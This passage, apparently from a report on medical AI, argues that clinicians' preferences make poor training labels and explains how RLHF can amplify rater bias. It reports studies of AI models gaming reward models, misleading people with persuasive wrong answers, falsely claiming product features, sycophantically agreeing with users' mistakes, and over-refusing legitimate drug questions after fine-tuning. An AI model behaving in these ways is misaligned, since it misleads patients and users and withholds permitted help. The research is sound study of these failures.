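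The 84% is also slightly too high for this audit because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Taking the majority of three raters would raise accuracy from 85% to 94% on the 300 easier pairs but lower it from 45% to 43% on the other 100, making overall accuracy 81%. With eleven raters, accuracy would be 99.7% on the easier pairs and 37% on the others, or 84% overall. The developer would have paid for eleven times as many judgements and improved overall accuracy, but the labels for the most persuasive mistakes would be worse.

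Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that reproduced these percentages for individual clinicians' choices would score the correct answer about 1.7 points higher than the wrong one in the easier pairs, but 0.2 points lower where the wrong answer is longer and more confident. Training it on the majority choices of three raters would widen that 0.2-point gap to 0.3 points, and using eleven raters would widen it to 0.5.

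Real raters' mistakes are rarely independent, so extra votes reduce noise less than these figures indicate, and they don't reduce the bias. To correct the bias, the developer has to give the raters better information, ask them a narrower question, or label those cases using the outcomes.

### Existing comparisons of preference and correctness

The closest published studies each lack some part of this audit. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models, made by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, so a negative difference means the clinician preferred the answer they had scored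 as less accurate or more harmful.

Elhassan and colleagues report that in a substantial share of votes, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one. They also found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. Both findings are a little weaker than they sound. The first includes ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe can reasonably choose the clearer one. The second groups completeness with length and clarity, but completeness matters medically when the missing part is a warning sign.

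The study's most preferred model had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for the second least preferred. This gap looks more alarming than the choices within pairs, but it is weaker evidence because the models didn't all answer the same cases.

A larger problem for judging diagnosis is that the study compares clinicians' preferences with the same clinicians' scores. A clinician who believes a wrong diagnosis will probably both prefer it and score it highly, so the researchers would count no contradiction. They could detect the mistake only by comparing the diagnosis with a verified outcome.

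Clinicians' stated reasons suggest that they often judge replies on something other than correctness. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 users of a website where clinicians ask their own questions and compare replies from two models. Users gave reasons for only 153 of these preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Preferred replies had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. After the researchers accounted for formatting and for which model had written the reply, bold text still predicted users' choices, but length did not.

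Two replies of those lengths total roughly 1,300 words and take about five minutes to read. Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds judging each pair. Some may have started reading while the text was still appearing, but many can't have read both replies in full. Others read closely enough to catch errors, such as a feature that one model had invented in a microscope slide. However, the website has no record of the correct answers, and Wu and colleagues warn that its users could favour replies that are persuasive but wrong.

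*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) is closer to the audit because the researchers knew which answers were correct. They had 46 physicians answer medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time when their own had been wrong, and resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time when their own had been right.

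Physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it carried a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Citations may not explain the whole difference, because the cited answers may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, a developer should include citations among the features the audit varies, because they seem to make physicians more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

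Clinicians can sometimes recognise a correct diagnosis. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Italian physicians rated how far they agreed with three diagnoses that ChatGPT proposed for one case. The correct diagnosis received a mean rating of 4.07, and the two wrong ones 2.57 and 1.82. ChatGPT had listed the correct diagnosis first, which may have raised its rating. The physicians also rated only one case, so the result doesn't show how well they would do when a wrong diagnosis is more persuasive than the correct one.

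Developers who replace clinicians with an AI judge would need to audit it in the same way. *CLExEval* (2026) asked four language models to judge answers that human reviewers had identified as clinical failures. GPT-4o-mini passed 68 of 142, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, passed all 138 that it judged. These are small, older models, and a current one may well be stricter. But the study also found a reason for the leniency that could apply to any judge, human or AI. At one level of the test, GPT-4o-mini's own answers scored 0.453 for diagnostic precision but 0.881 for communication, so little in the writing would warn a reader that the diagnosis was weak.

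### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many developers check their raters by measuring how often the raters agree with one another, which is easier than an audit because it doesn't require outcome data. Disagreement does limit how accurate the raters can be. If exactly one answer in each pair is correct and two clinicians choose differently in 20% of pairs, one of them is wrong in each of those pairs, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

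Agreement between clinicians is much weaker evidence that their preferences pick the correct diagnosis. Two clinicians who are each right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, and on every pair if they make the same mistakes.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. Their disagreement matters for training as well as testing, since some developers turn such criteria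 into rewards.

The researchers also divided the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no labels by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%. The researchers attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. That share includes real differences in quality between responses, which physicians may agree on, as well as physicians' reactions to particular cases and chance, so it doesn't measure disagreement. These three components can't be separated in this data because 94.1% of cases had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice.

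The breakdown suggests that a few unusually harsh or lenient graders aren't the main source of disagreement, so a developer is unlikely to gain much by excluding them. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also couldn't reliably predict which cases would divide physicians. Their best attempt, using features such as length and wording, scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

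Other physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, the graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. This is an odds ratio of 2.55, where the odds are the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.01.

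Giving raters the full record should therefore reduce disagreement, but much of it would remain, because the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation. Physicians also agreed about as often when medicine had no settled answer as when there was no uncertainty, which is another reason not to treat agreement as truth. They may have been agreeing that a response handled the uncertainty well, which doesn't establish what the patient has.

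Even specialists examining tissue under a microscope disagree, more often about some diagnoses than others. In one test, 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies, and 75.3% of their 6,900 readings matched the diagnosis of a three-expert panel. They matched 96% of the time when the panel had diagnosed invasive cancer, but 48% of the time when it had diagnosed atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. For atypia, 35% of readings were less serious than the panel's and 17% were more serious. The researchers chose many borderline biopsies, so the overall figure understates agreement in everyday practice.

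The panel's diagnosis was also open to doubt, since its members had all agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before they discussed them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who read the same atypia slide twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. An expert panel is a sound reference standard for an audit of invasive cancer diagnoses, but for atypia the developer would do better to find out what happened to the patients.

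Psychiatry has no such follow-up test to fall back on. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how reliably clinicians could apply the draft criteria for the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

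$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of 23 diagnoses, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40, which the researchers called good or very good. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of patients, compared with 58% by chance.

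The field trials paper warns that a diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Clinicians can agree about who has a fever, for example, even though fever is not a single disease. For depression, a developer can compare raters' choices with separate expert interviews, but has to publish how well the experts agree with each other alongside the result, because a rater who matches one expert 70% of the time may be doing as well as a second expert would.

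### When clinicians preferred the less "accurate" model

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared a measure of correctness with clinicians' preferences, using 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. They trained a small medical language model to read a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history. The model then had to explain its reasoning and give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 types of assisted reproduction, a drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose.

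They began with supervised fine-tuning on the decisions in the records. Another language model had written the accompanying reasoning, guided by examples that two physicians had prepared. The researchers then tried three ways of improving the result:

- For DPO, they paired the recorded plan, as the preferred answer, with the fine-tuned model's own output, as the rejected one. No clinician compared the two.
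- For GRPO, they rewarded answers for matching the record on infertility type, treatment, regimen and dose. The reward didn't cover the initial diagnosis.
- For in-context learning, they did no further training and put written guidelines into the prompt.

The table gives the percentage of the models' decisions that matched the records. The average covers infertility type, treatment and regimen.

| Method | Average accuracy | Treatment | Regimen | Initial diagnosis, exact match |
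|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.69% | 73.81% | 63.70% | 16.08% |
| In-context learning | 75.01% | 74.76% | 59.44% | 16.09% |
| DPO | 76.04% | 75.03% | 60.90% | 4.63% |
| GRPO | 77.14% | 76.49% | 62.36% | 20.32% |

GRPO has the best average, but it beats supervised fine-tuning by only 0.45 percentage points. With three decisions for each of about 820 test patients, that is about 11 decisions out of 2,460. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and it could easily be due to chance.

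Physicians then reviewed 100 cases and picked the best of three answers without knowing the source of each. They chose the supervised model's answer 51.2% of the time, GRPO's 26.2% and the original physician's plan 22.7%. They gave the two models much closer ratings on separate five-point scales. The supervised model scored 4.04 for diagnostic accuracy and GRPO scored 3.99, which wasn't a significant difference. The supervised model also led by 4.17 to 4.08 for reasoning and 4.21 to 4.09 for feasibility. Picking a single best answer turned these small differences into a lead of almost two to one. The physicians also found irrelevant or fabricated content more often in the supervised model's answers (18.6%) than in GRPO's (15.0%).

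Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, in which training that improves accuracy makes clinicians trust a model less. But they measured accuracy as agreement with one hospital's physicians, and didn't measure whether the treatment worked. The physicians' original plans would score 100% by that standard, yet the reviewers chose them least often. The reviewers may have been misled by better-written reasoning, or they may equally have noticed that a different plan suited the patient better, since several regimens can be valid for the same person. The study therefore doesn't show that the clinicians were wrong.

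The DPO result isn't evidence against clinicians' preferences either, because the researchers built the pairs from records. It does show that an average across decisions can hide a large drop in diagnostic accuracy. DPO cut exact matches on the initial diagnosis from 16.08% to 4.63%, and the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis from 87.45% to 41.29%, while average accuracy on the other decisions fell by less than one point. Liu and colleagues suggest that long passages of text common to both answers diluted the training signal. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. In 300 of the 1,678 cases selected for this stage, the fine-tuned model had already given the recorded treatment and regimen, but the researchers still used its answer as the rejected one. Using only pairs with exactly one correct answer would have avoided this.

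Data on pregnancies and complications would only partly show whether the reviewers chose well, because the hospital could learn how a patient fared on the plan she received but not how she would have fared on the plan the model proposed. A diagnosis is easier to audit because the man with chest pain either is or isn't having a heart attack, whichever answer a clinician prefers.

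## How training for approval can make a diagnostic model worse

If an audit finds that clinicians prefer wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, a model trained on their ratings can still give wrong answers nearly every time. RLHF shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers rather than matching the raters' percentages. If the penalty for departing from the original model is weak enough, a small but consistent difference in score can give the higher-scoring answers nearly all the probability.

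### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Researchers call the exact solution of the RLHF objective the optimal policy. As a formula, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and the other symbols are as before. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose the model has two possible answers to the man with chest pain. At the start it gives the reassuring reflux answer 30% of the time and the heart-attack answer 70% of the time. Raters prefer the reflux answer 60% of the time, which are odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model therefore scores the reflux answer log 1.5, or about 0.41 points, higher. Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for the other removes $Z$ and leaves

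$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{reflux})}{\pi^*(\text{heart attack})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the reflux answer by 1.5, and its share rises to 39%. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the share rises to 96%. This has the same effect as counting one weak preference ten times, as if it were independent evidence from ten raters.

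The table gives the share of reflux answers after training, for raters who lean each way.

| Penalty | Raters choose the reflux answer 60% of the time | Raters choose the heart-attack answer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 22% |
| β = 0.5 | 49% | 16% |
| β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.7% |

Before training, this model would wrongly reassure 90 of the 300 heart-attack patients in the emergency department if they all described their pain to it. After training with raters who lean towards reflux, that number would rise to 117 at $\beta = 1$ and to 288 at $\beta = 0.1$, even though the raters chose the right answer four times in ten.

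Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes an unwanted kind of answer more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for those answers than for the rest. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) This amounts to comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high-scoring answers can decide the outcome when it is weak.

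For example, suppose every correct answer scores 0. Of the wrong answers, nine in ten are clumsy and score −1, while one in ten is persuasive and scores +2. Wrong answers then average −0.7, so the raters appear to be penalizing them. If 30% of answers are wrong before training, training with $\beta = 2$ cuts that share to 26%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 71%, and nearly all of those wrong answers are persuasive. Training can therefore produce more wrong answers even when they score lower on average than correct ones, which is another reason to audit the most persuasive mistakes separately.

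Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has almost nothing to amplify if the starting model is nearly certain of the right answer. But this offers little protection when the penalty is weak. If the model initially gives the reflux answer 1% of the time and raters prefer that answer 60% of the time, training raises its share to only 1.5% at $\beta = 1$, but to 37% at $\beta = 0.1$.

These calculations are idealised. A real model has countless possible answers, training only approximates the exact solution, and a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after preference training to find out what RLHF does in practice. Testing only the finished chatbot can reveal a fault, but the cause could equally be the chatbot's pretraining data, fine-tuning examples or standing instructions.

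### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Overoptimisation occurs when an optimiser exploits the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They used one large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

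The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score that training was maximising went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The score is back at its starting value when $\log d = a/b$. According to this formula, then, a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as it should, measured by $d$, loses everything it had gained.

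Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and they improved steadily with more data. In this setting, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early. It slowed the model down but didn't give a better gold score at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses the penalty still has to know when to stop training, and can't tell that from the reward model's score.

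The gold model stood in for raters, so the falling curve represents a loss of approval. If raters prefer reassuring wrong answers, diagnostic accuracy may fall even sooner, from the first step of training, while approval is still rising.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that scores rise and then fall in a similar way under methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The 2022 formula fitted those results too. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, even though length seemed an obvious possible cause, since models can win comparisons by writing more.

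*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A hospital therefore can't use their results to calculate in advance how many clinicians' comparisons make a given amount of training safe. Instead, a developer has to check accuracy on cases with verified outcomes as training proceeds. Each type of decision needs its own check, because a good average can hide a collapse in one of them, as it did for initial diagnoses in the infertility study.

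### Persuasion without accuracy

Some overoptimised answers are plainly bad, so developers can catch them by reading a few samples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the worse possibility that RLHF makes mistakes harder to spot.

Researchers trained a small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then read the model's argument with the passage available and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies.

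After RLHF, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

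Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. But they had noticed that people usually check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The result is therefore better evidence about weak tests than about preferences.

The whole study should now be read with caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed its code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. A reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic. In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critics call it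 clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they dispute whether this experiment demonstrated it. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separately compares models before and after RLHF. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. The main test is a simulated shop, where a customer sees three products and their prices and asks whether any has a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see a list of the products' features. Across 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no mention of it, and recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

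| What the list said about the cheapest product | Claims before RLHF | Claims after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta, and an older Llama model changed in much the same way. Before RLHF, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn very little from hearing "yes". Yet more than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top rating for satisfaction. If a triage model assured 68% of patients with heart attacks and 98% of patients without them that their hearts were fine, its patients might be just as satisfied until some of them collapsed.

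Some of the misleading statements were true. One assistant had no information about the type of screen on two televisions. After RLHF, it told a customer who wanted an OLED screen that both "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". Liang and colleagues estimate that true but misleading statements did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices after RLHF as before. The medical equivalent would be to tell the man with chest pain only that most burning pain after lunch comes from the stomach.

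The shop differs greatly from a hospital. The training aimed at immediate user satisfaction in a setting where a disappointing truth could lose a sale, which is close to the worst case. In the same models, misleading truths became 57.8% more frequent in the shop, but only about 8% more frequent across a wider set of 100 assistant roles and 4% on political questions. Misleading truths are also hard to judge, since people who labelled examples agreed little better than chance. The assistants' claims about product features are firmer evidence, because the researchers could compare them with the list.

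### Lost calibration

RLHF can also make a model's probabilities less accurate. In the best-known early example, OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report showed that before post-training, the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was clearly worse after post-training.

Judging by the optimal policy, this can happen even if the raters have no bias. Take a group of patients of whom 20% are having heart attacks and 80% have reflux. A calibrated starting model gives the two diagnoses probabilities of 20% and 80%. Suppose raters choose each diagnosis as often as it is correct, so they pick reflux 80% of the time. The starting odds for reflux are 4 to 1, and with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies them by 4, which counts the frequency of reflux a second time. The model's probability of a heart attack falls to 6%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls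 to 1.5%, which is below the department's 2% threshold for a work-up. The department would then send home a group in which one patient in five is having a heart attack, even though no rater was careless.

This calculation is about the probability that the model names each diagnosis, not a probability it states in its reply. Raters may like or dislike a statement such as "about a 20% chance", just as they may any other text in the reply.

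Liang and colleagues found a different kind of failure. They asked their models multiple-choice questions about the products' features and treated the probability of each option as the model's belief. RLHF degraded these estimates far less than it degraded the models' claims. They conclude that RLHF weakened the models' tendency to report the truth more than their ability to track it. Their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the models and tasks were different. Together, the two results mean that a hospital can't use the accuracy of a model's written claims to judge the accuracy of its probabilities, or the reverse.

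DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, explains why a model's wording needs to be checked separately from its probabilities. If a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. DeVilling blames raters who penalise doubt and reward polish. His essay is philosophical and offers no new measurements of how strongly they do so, but the distinction between probabilities and wording is sound. A triage nurse who sees only "This is reflux" can't use an accurate 20% estimate that the software doesn't display.

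None of this makes poor calibration permanent, since a developer can use a reward that scores the probabilities themselves.

### Agreeing with the patient

Patients often have a theory about what is wrong. The man with chest pain may write, "I think it's just reflux." A model that agrees with him at the expense of accuracy is showing a tendency called sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

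The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple way of optimising for a reward without further training. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. The experiment connects the reward to the behaviour, which tests of finished chatbots can't do, but its questions tested general knowledge, so the 30% to 40% figure isn't an estimate for diagnosis.

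Raters may reward agreement with a mistake because they find it kinder or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but it is a good reason to be wary of ratings from patients about their own diagnoses. For example, a man who is convinced that he has reflux is poorly placed to judge an answer that agrees with him.

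In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed what they said. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's usual evaluations and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, its explanation is an informed judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison. The episode still shows that user approval can rise during a change that the developer soon considers a mistake.

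Two medical studies tested finished models. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Its example request is "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol", which makes no sense because Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so if they complied, it would not be because they didn't know the two drugs were the same.

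GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests of this kind, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best but rejected only 21.

Changing the prompt fixed much of this problem. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs before answering, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason. Llama3-8B also began to refuse, but usually without explaining what was wrong with the request.

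Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. Both models also improved on questions about singers, writers and places with two names, and their scores on general and medical tests hardly changed. But they refused some reasonable requests too. Out of 20, GPT-4o-mini granted 15 and Llama3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. A pharmacist might disagree if a model refused 8 of 20 legitimate questions, though 20 questions are too few to estimate the rate well.

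In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their answers when challenged over a longer conversation. They gave ten models 897 published clinical cases to diagnose and 1,000 yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Another model then challenged each answer four times, first with mild confusion, then a misconception, then a personal anecdote, and finally open doubt about the AI's credibility. The table shows how often four of the ten models kept their original answers.

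| Model | Diagnosis kept after one challenge | Diagnosis kept after four | Research answer kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |

A model that keeps its diagnosis when challenged isn't necessarily a better diagnostician, because the diagnosis may be wrong. Kim and colleagues analysed correctness only for the research questions. GPT-5 initially got 70.9% of its 1,000 answers right, but over four challenges it abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Of the roughly 174 answers it kept, only about 82 (47%) were right, so its persistence was not a sign of accuracy.

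Part of this gap may come from the format. The models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, perhaps because a hedged answer is harder to argue against. If many of those answers were wrong, they would make the models seem more likely to keep wrong answers in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to keep a correct answer than a wrong one, but it abandoned most of its correct answers as well as most of its wrong ones.

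Other details of the test also affect the rankings. The researchers limited the Claude models to short replies and left their extended reasoning off. Every model looked steadier when Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether an answer had changed. All ten models came out before 2026, so a hospital should repeat the test on the version it intends to use.

Kim et al. and Chen et al. both link sycophancy to RLHF, but neither study compared the same model before and after RLHF. The large differences between companies' products suggest that developers can influence how sycophantic a model is, but they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

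### Whether better raters would fix it

Defenders of RLHF can reply that the algorithm works as intended and the fault lies in what raters rewarded. The arithmetic supports this: if raters chose the heart-attack answer 60% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would almost eliminate the reflux answer. Shapira and colleagues likewise conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias already present in the reward.

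*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) rejects this defence. It argues that a choice between two answers reduces everything a rater cares about to a single vote, and that agreement with the user is a feature simple enough to still come through. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. This is plausible for more data of the same kind, since extra votes from raters who share a bias only reinforce it. But the claim is too strong if it covers all comparisons. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored the correction higher on most questions, and a rater who knows the blood test result can tell which answer has the right diagnosis.

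If raters need to see the result to choose reliably, the developer is mostly training the model on a verified outcome instead of on approval. Wen and colleagues report that rewarding their model for correct answers made it more accurate and much less likely to mislead people when it was wrong. Critics found serious bugs in their code, so the comparison needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

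The other proposed fix is targeted training, which can work well on a narrow fault, as Chen and colleagues showed when they taught refusals with 300 examples. Shapira and colleagues derive a more general method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the chest-pain example, it would be 0.41 points, the advantage that raters gave the reflux answer. They haven't tested this minimal penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

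At best, the penalty returns the reflux answer to its original 30%. It also requires the developer to know which of the user's beliefs are false. The developer can easily look this up when someone asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, but when a man says that his chest pain is just reflux, the developer would have to diagnose him to know whether he is wrong.

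## Collect verified outcomes and train on them directly

Nobody can tell from a conversation whether a man's chest pain is only reflux, as he believes. A month later, the hospital can usually tell from his blood tests and from whether he came back, needed an operation or died. A developer who collects these facts for thousands of past patients can train a model to predict them without asking raters to guess each patient's diagnosis.

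Training on verified outcomes is routine. Most of the difficulty is in collecting them, because many entries in hospital records look like verified outcomes but aren't.

### What each kind of label establishes

A reference standard is the test or procedure a developer accepts as settling whether a patient had the disease. The table ranks five common sources of labels from strongest to weakest.

| Source of the label | Example for chest pain | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
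|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue or laboratory confirmation | An X-ray of the coronary arteries shows a blockage | The disease was there | Only patients whom someone suspected get the test |
| Follow-up | No heart attack or death within 30 days | Whether the disease showed itself in that time | The patient may go to another hospital, or fall ill with something new |
| Expert panel with all later information | Three cardiologists review the whole record | The best explanation in hindsight | The panel may share a mistake |
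| One clinician's reading | The emergency doctor's diagnosis | What one person believed at the time | It includes that person's errors |
| Billing code | A claim for treating a heart attack | What the hospital charged for | Coding habits and payment rules differ |

Even a laboratory result may not confirm the diagnosis. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) asks which variable a heart-attack model actually predicts. The physiological event is a blockage in an artery that feeds the heart, but the data may contain only a troponin result or a change on the electrocardiogram. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle dies, which can have causes other than a blockage. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) notes that no test in the emergency department can diagnose a blockage. The definitive test is catheterisation,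 in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays, but few patients have it. Developers who train a model on troponin results should therefore say that it predicts those results, not blockages.

The ranking doesn't hold for every disease. Pathologists disagree so often about borderline breast biopsies that later follow-up can be more reliable. The strongest labels also tend to be available for the fewest patients, so developers often have to combine sources.

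In breast screening, for example, researchers verify outcomes through biopsies and follow-up. At the Swedish hospitals in *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, tissue confirmed every cancer, but only women with suspicious images had a biopsy. For women whom screening clears, researchers have to wait to see whether cancer appears. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* counted a suspicious area as malignant if tissue confirmed a cancer there at the time or within 24 months of a negative assessment, and *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* used three years of follow-up. A longer wait catches more missed cancers, but also some that developed after the scan.

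A cheaper option is to train on radiologists' written assessments. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* describes screening archives, in which the radiologist's assessment of each examination is known, as a suitable training database. Those archives are huge, but a model trained only on the assessments would learn to call an image normal when radiologists usually do, even if it shows a cancer they usually miss.

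### Scores that reward the true probability

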